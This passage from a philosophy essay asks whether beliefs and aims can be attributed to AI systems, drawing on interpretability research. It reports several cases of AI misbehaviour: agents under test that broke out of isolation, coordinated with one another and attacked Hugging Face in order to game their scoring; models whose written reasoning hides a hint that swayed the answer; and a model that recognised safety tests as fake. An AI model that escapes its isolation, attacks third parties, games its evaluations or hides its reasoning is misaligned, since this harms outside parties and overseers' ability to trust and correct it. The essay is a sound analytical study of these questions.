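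Another reply is that the machine's dispositions differ from a person's, because its table runs out after an hour and a person could go on talking. Block's team could prepare a longer table, and since every human life is finite, some finite table would cover a lifetime of conversation. The behaviourist might answer that a person would have gone on replying sensibly if she had lived to be 300, while any given table stops somewhere. But she would also need a brain that lasted and enough memory for three centuries of talk. When we say that she would have continued, we suppose that these limits are gone and that whatever produces her replies still works in the same way, so we are using a fact about her internal workings to say what she is disposed to do.

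The behaviourist can avoid this by accepting that the machine is intelligent. That is consistent, but I think it concedes too much. When someone asks the machine for advice, it can't consider what they have said, because somebody settled its reply before they were born. Someone who holds that belief is a pattern of dispositions has a better answer, at least if she includes experiences in the pattern, as Schwitzgebel does. She can deny that the machine has experiences. Interpretationists could add a condition that rules out stored replies, but that condition would be about how the machine works inside.

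Smolin and Wilder's method couldn't detect a lookup machine either. If the people who wrote the table had consistent opinions about kidney patients, a single number for each patient would predict the machine's answers very well, but the number would describe opinions those people once held.

### What the OpenAI agents were trying to do

People who investigate what AI systems did often need to ascribe aims as well as beliefs, and they can't always choose their questions in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out why.

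METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. One would naturally suspect instead that they were trying to steal the answers. Both explanations fit the break-in, and both fit the further aim of getting a passing score. Many of the agents could not have passed honestly, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

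The agents' other behaviour helps to decide between the two. Within hours of starting to share information, they had a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. An agent that only wanted answers could have handed one in and stopped. But after reading a paper about the test, the agents thought that the scorer would also check *how* they had got the answer, and would disqualify them for using the wrong method. On that assumption, the answer was useless until they knew more about the scorer. Agents sometimes even warned newcomers not to look at the answer, in case having seen it counted against them, which would be very odd if they only wanted answers.

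As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put this check in place, and the answers would have been accepted. So the agents' efforts have to be explained by a false belief about how the test worked, as with Maxi's search for his chocolate. The agents in these runs picked up the belief from what they read during the test, and a fresh copy of the same model would have started without it.

METR's evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Shevlin's warning about what models write of themselves applies here, but the explanation doesn't rest on an agent's description of its own motives. It also draws on how the agents used their results. Someone who says the agents were only playing hackers would have to add that those hackers believed there was a strict scorer, since otherwise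 the warnings make no sense.

The evidence calls for caution because the records were incomplete and so numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Even if an aim explains the whole effort, some agents may not have shared it. One agent handed out a large share of the work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks traceable to it. Some of them may have been doing what another agent asked, with no particular interest in the scorer.

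METR's explanation, unlike its rival, predicts that if researchers convinced a new group of agents that the scorer checks only the answer, the agents would hand in the answers they already have and lose interest in the scorer. If they did, we would have good reason to keep describing them by their aims. We still wouldn't know what had changed in the model, because the researchers would have altered only what the agents read.

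## Language models from inside: finding and changing intermediate states

Researchers can also change what happens inside a model without changing the text it reads. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the list through a series of layers that each add something to it. Researchers can read and overwrite any of these numbers while the model runs.

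Researchers usually read a model's intermediate states before trying to change them. A common tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that sees only the activations and learns to guess something about the text. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) gives the example of a probe that guesses whether the original sentence given to a translation model was in English or French. If the probe guesses well, the activations carry that information. But the model may not use it, just as a street map carries information about the printer's ink that nobody uses to navigate.

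So researchers also alter the pattern they have found and run the model again on the same text. If they were right about what the pattern represents, the output should change to match. Damaging a state that carries information about parts of speech should spoil the model's grammar. If the damage only makes the model confuse dogs with horses, the researchers have misidentified the state.

### The state containing Dallas

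*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital. We can't tell from the answer whether the model did the same or had memorised the ending of a very similar sentence in training.

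Single units in such a model are hard to interpret because each one tends to do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million units called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. The researchers sorted the features that were active on the Dallas sentence into groups and traced which groups strengthened which others. Much simplified, they found two routes that meet at the answer:

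Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say "Austin"

They also found signs of a shortcut working alongside these steps. The stand-in only approximates Claude, so the diagram was a hypothesis, and they tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

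Then they replaced the middle step. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they reran the Dallas sentence with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Unlike in the placebo study and the typing experiments, a change in outward circumstances can't explain the new answer, because the researchers changed only the middle of the chain and the text still mentioned Dallas. Skinner had argued that to change an animal's behaviour, a psychologist must change its circumstances anyway, but that isn't true of Claude. The result also counts against the idea that Claude had only memorised a link between the sentence and "Austin", because such a link wouldn't lead us to expect "Sacramento".

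The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which is more drastic than switching them off. A sceptic might therefore object that they pushed the model into a condition that never occurs naturally. That is a fair worry about any single result, but a merely damaged model would be unlikely to answer with the capital of the state that the researchers had put in.

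Another of their cases has the same structure as Miller's diagram for thirst. Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs on the right, and abnormal liver tests, and had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "pre-eclampsia" didn't appear in the question, but features for it were active. The patient's details helped activate them, pregnancy most strongly, and they strengthened both answers. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer became loss of appetite, which fits a gall-bladder problem, the other diagnosis whose features had been active.

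Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The cases show that a language model can have intermediate states with an identifiable function, but they don't show how much of its behaviour depends on those states.

### "Carried the 1"

The same model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When the researchers asked how it got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

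Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found two routes running side by side instead of this procedure. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers found the same routes when the request for an explanation followed the sum.

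The step for last digits was also active in text that didn't ask Claude to add anything. One example was a list of references, where Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal's numbering makes the year 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the step was again adding a 9 and a 6. When the researchers replaced it with the step for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A theorist who listed separate rules for sums and for references would have had no reason to expect one change to affect both.

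Claude's false account of its method need not be a lie. Claude learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but it learned to do sums by a different process, as training adjusted its connections until the answers came out right. Nothing in that training required its explanations to match its method. Logan and Crump's typists were in a similar position when they reported their errors, but with a language model, researchers can compare the account with the process directly.

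### States that a model can put into words

Even if a model can't report how it adds, it may be able to report other internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues described a way to look for states that a model can readily put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, depends on a calculation for each layer of the model. The researchers work out how a tiny change in the activations at that layer would change the activations at the end, where the model chooses its words. They average this over a thousand varied texts:

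J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer)

The average, J, is a large table of numbers, since each activation can affect many others. From J, the researchers obtain a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later, in many kinds of text. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text by accident.

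The researchers can also swap two words in the model's activations. Suppose, for simplicity, that the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" are at right angles, and that the activations contain 3 units of soccer and 0.5 units of rugby. The swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". After the swap, it said "Rugby".

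This is less surprising than the Dallas result, because the researchers built the lens to find states that lead to words. They therefore tested whether other states that carry the same concept would have the same effect. They recorded the pattern of activations that distinguished one concept from a hundred others, and split it into a part that a few of the lens's directions could account for and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 or 7% of the pattern's variation. They then repeated the exchange with each part, at equal strength, and counted how often the substituted item appeared among the model's five most likely answers.

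| What the researchers exchanged | Substitute among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of each concept's pattern that the lens captures | 59% |
| The remainder of the pattern | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens's directions held fixed | No effect |

So most of the model's information about soccer seems able to affect what it reports thinking of only through the small part that the lens picks out. Gurnee and colleagues found that this part has other functions too. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote only about the painting. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. The model could still write fluently with this part suppressed,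 but it struggled with harder reasoning.

A further experiment helps to explain cases like the sum. The model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective ("unacceptable"), but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" was active at three places in the same passage. The model used the information in both cases, but the information took a reportable form only when the question required it. Elga and Rayo's access tables record this kind of difference between what a person can do and what she can answer but don't explain it, whereas here researchers can see part of the explanation.

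Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with *global workspace theory*, on which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. By "accessible" they mean only available for report and reasoning, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They also note that the brain's workspace depends on looping signals, whereas the model's operates within a single pass through its layers. Two neuroscientists who work on the theory questioned them before the report was final, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache 2026) discusses what the comparison implies about consciousness. The lens is also limited to concepts that the model can express with a single item of its vocabulary, so it misses many phrases and nearly all complete thoughts.

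### Reasoning on the page

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this intermediate step, and it can affect the answer, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's study. But it can also leave out the factor that changed the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had probably prompted it.

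Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The lens gives more recent evidence that important states can be missing from the text, though it doesn't give a comparable percentage. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active in Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests, which suggests that it had recognised them as tests. Removing these states could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Explaining its good behaviour by good aims alone would therefore leave out part of the cause.

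Developers could try to solve the problem by training models to report honestly, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to succeed, even if all the feedback is correct. For example, developers might train a system to answer questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can check its answers about rainfall, but not about whether the sun was shining, because nobody recorded that. A system that gives its real opinion and one that gives whatever its trainers would mark as correct can receive identical feedback. Friedl and colleagues don't show how likely training is to produce a system that isn't honest. But because good answers in training can't guarantee that a model's reports match its internal states, there is reason to examine those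 states separately.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also perform very well without having the intermediate state we would expect. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the force that Newton used to explain them.

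They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these sequences. It had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it had never seen.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the model had been using something like this law, it should need very little extra training to predict forces. The researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

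Next they trained it on the strength of the force in ten thousand solar systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the results. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of m₁ and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities to start from, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

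One could object that the test was unfair because a model given only paths has almost no way to learn a planet's mass, but this doesn't explain the failure in our own solar system. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, and the strength of the force can't be worked out without that mass. For our solar system, though, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the masses dropped out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

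Another objection is that the study tests how the model *learns* a new task, not which states it uses for the old one. Vafa and colleagues intend this, because they think that someone who understands an orbit can apply that understanding to a new question after a few examples, and that a model which really tracked masses and forces would do so too. Their result is strong evidence that this model lacked a general-purpose grasp of gravitation, but weaker evidence about what the model had instead. They suggest it had a collection of rules of thumb that each work in some conditions.

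Researchers trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained them a little further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The models seemed to track just enough of the position to continue the game legally. So a researcher who finds something inside such a model that correlates with the complete board may have found a cruder state that was sufficient for the training task.

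### Memory or representation?

Othello also has a part in Yetman's argument against the view that language models only look things up in what they have memorised. He begins with four conditions, and holds that an internal state represents something if it meets all of them:

- *Information:* the state carries information about the thing.
- *Exploitability:* the system is able to use that information.
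- *Behaviour:* using it lets the system cope with that thing in varied conditions.
- *Role:* the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The conditions exclude much of what people in machine learning call a "representation". The word often refers there to any activity between input and output, and language models trivially have representations in that sense.

Yetman then argues that a system that only looks up stored answers can't answer a question that isn't in its table, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12. Yet some models do well on new cases. In a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, a network trained on lists of Othello moves made legal moves 99.98% of the time, even when a quarter of the possible games were left out of its training. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, a language model saw sixty colour codes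 with their names and had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were matched at random. To check that the model wasn't remembering the codes, the researchers shifted them all in a way that preserved the relations between the colours, and the model did just as well, at 36%.

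Defenders of the lookup view can reply that the model may retrieve an *approximate* match, as a crude translator might treat the unfamiliar word "kitty" like "kitten" because the two share several pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the stored letter patterns are then representations too. That seems right by his conditions, but it makes his conclusion easier to accept than it sounds, because someone who thinks that language models rely only on superficial resemblances could agree that they represent those resemblances.

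He also doesn't think that success on new cases proves that a system has a representation. Maha is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to collect the children from a school that she has never driven to from there. She brings the children home. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the neighbourhood. We can't tell which from her success. The orbit model may be like a driver whose lucky habit fails in another city.

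So Yetman wants evidence from inside the network, which already existed for Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a probe that used the network's activations to classify each square as empty, holding the player's own piece, or holding the opponent's. Then they altered the activations so that a piece changed sides, and the network's next moves became legal for the altered board. An earlier probe, which classified the squares as black or white, had succeeded only in a more complicated form. The network apparently represented pieces as the player's own or the opponent's rather than as black or white, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

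These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. A state can guide a network's moves, as altering the state shows, and still not help the network learn something new about the board. Yetman's requirement about varied conditions has no fixed threshold, and he accepts that whether a system meets it depends partly on which tasks we want to explain. A network's encoding of the board counts as a representation when we are explaining its legal moves, but may not when we ask whether it understands the game.

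### Are such states beliefs or aims?

Yetman leaves open whether any of this amounts to belief. The philosopher David Chalmers took up the question in 2025 under the name *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Dallas is in Texas or wanting to win a game. One goal is thought logging, his term for keeping a running record of everything the system believes, wants and intends as it works.

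Most of the states in the studies above don't meet this standard. An active Texas feature shows that Texas has come up, but not whether the model is asserting something about Texas, asking about it, or writing a story in which Dallas has moved to Oklahoma. To log a belief, researchers would need to find how the model combines *Dallas*, *Texas* and *is in*, and what distinguishes treating the combination as true from merely entertaining it.

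Goldstein and Levinstein base their case for internal representations on experiments much like those with Othello. They leave open the separate question of whether a language model also has stable dispositions to act, of the kind that beliefs and desires would produce. A model might represent a great deal but act on it so erratically that it would be misleading to say it wanted anything.

Much of the early work on belief looked for a "truth direction", a pattern in the activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could often tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tried probes of this kind on the same statements with "not" added, and some did worse than chance, which showed that they hadn't been detecting truth. Later studies found patterns that carry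 over better to new topics, and one found two directions, only one of which works for both affirmative and negative statements.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a better probe would not be enough. They describe the usual procedure as a checklist. Herrmann and Levinstein, for example, require a belief state to be generally accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across topics, and guide what the system does. Researchers call a state a belief if it meets all these requirements.

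However, states other than belief could also pass. Friedman and Duede's example is *acceptance*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. An engineer may accept, when designing a structure, that a cable will bear only half the load she believes it will. She uses this assumption in her calculations and has to make it fit with her other assumptions, but she would drop it if she were hanging a picture. We tell the two apart by changing the situation. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, while acceptances vary with the stakes. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't distinguish them, because the stakes don't vary across the list.

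Their point is sound as a criticism of probes used alone. It is a weaker objection to studies like the one with Dallas, which already measure what the model does after each change. Behaviour has the opposite weakness, as Maha's drive shows. Friedman and Duede want researchers to keep looking inside models, but to combine this with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings, and to use the behaviour to decide what to call the states they find. A dispositionalist would readily agree, and a representationalist can too if she takes the behaviour as evidence of the state's causal role.

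We can ask similar questions about aims. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed how the second line ended, but changing them anywhere else had no effect. This looks like a small plan, the kind Ryle thought people were too ready to imagine behind every clever act. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so this kind of planning isn't behind all of Claude's rhymes. An intention should also survive some distraction and fit with the agent's other intentions, and a word chosen one line ahead is little evidence of either.

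The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be a better test. METR ascribed to them a false belief about how strict the scorer was. If researchers could find a state in the model that carried this belief, they could remove it and leave the agents' messages unchanged. If the agents then submitted the answers they already had, the state would have had the effect METR attributed to the belief. But the agents might only have assumed that the scorer was strict as a precaution, without believing it. To find out, the researchers could leave the state in place and remove almost all of the penalty for a rejected answer. Agents that had been taking a precaution should then stop taking it, while agents that believed the scorer was strict should still expect it to reject their answers.
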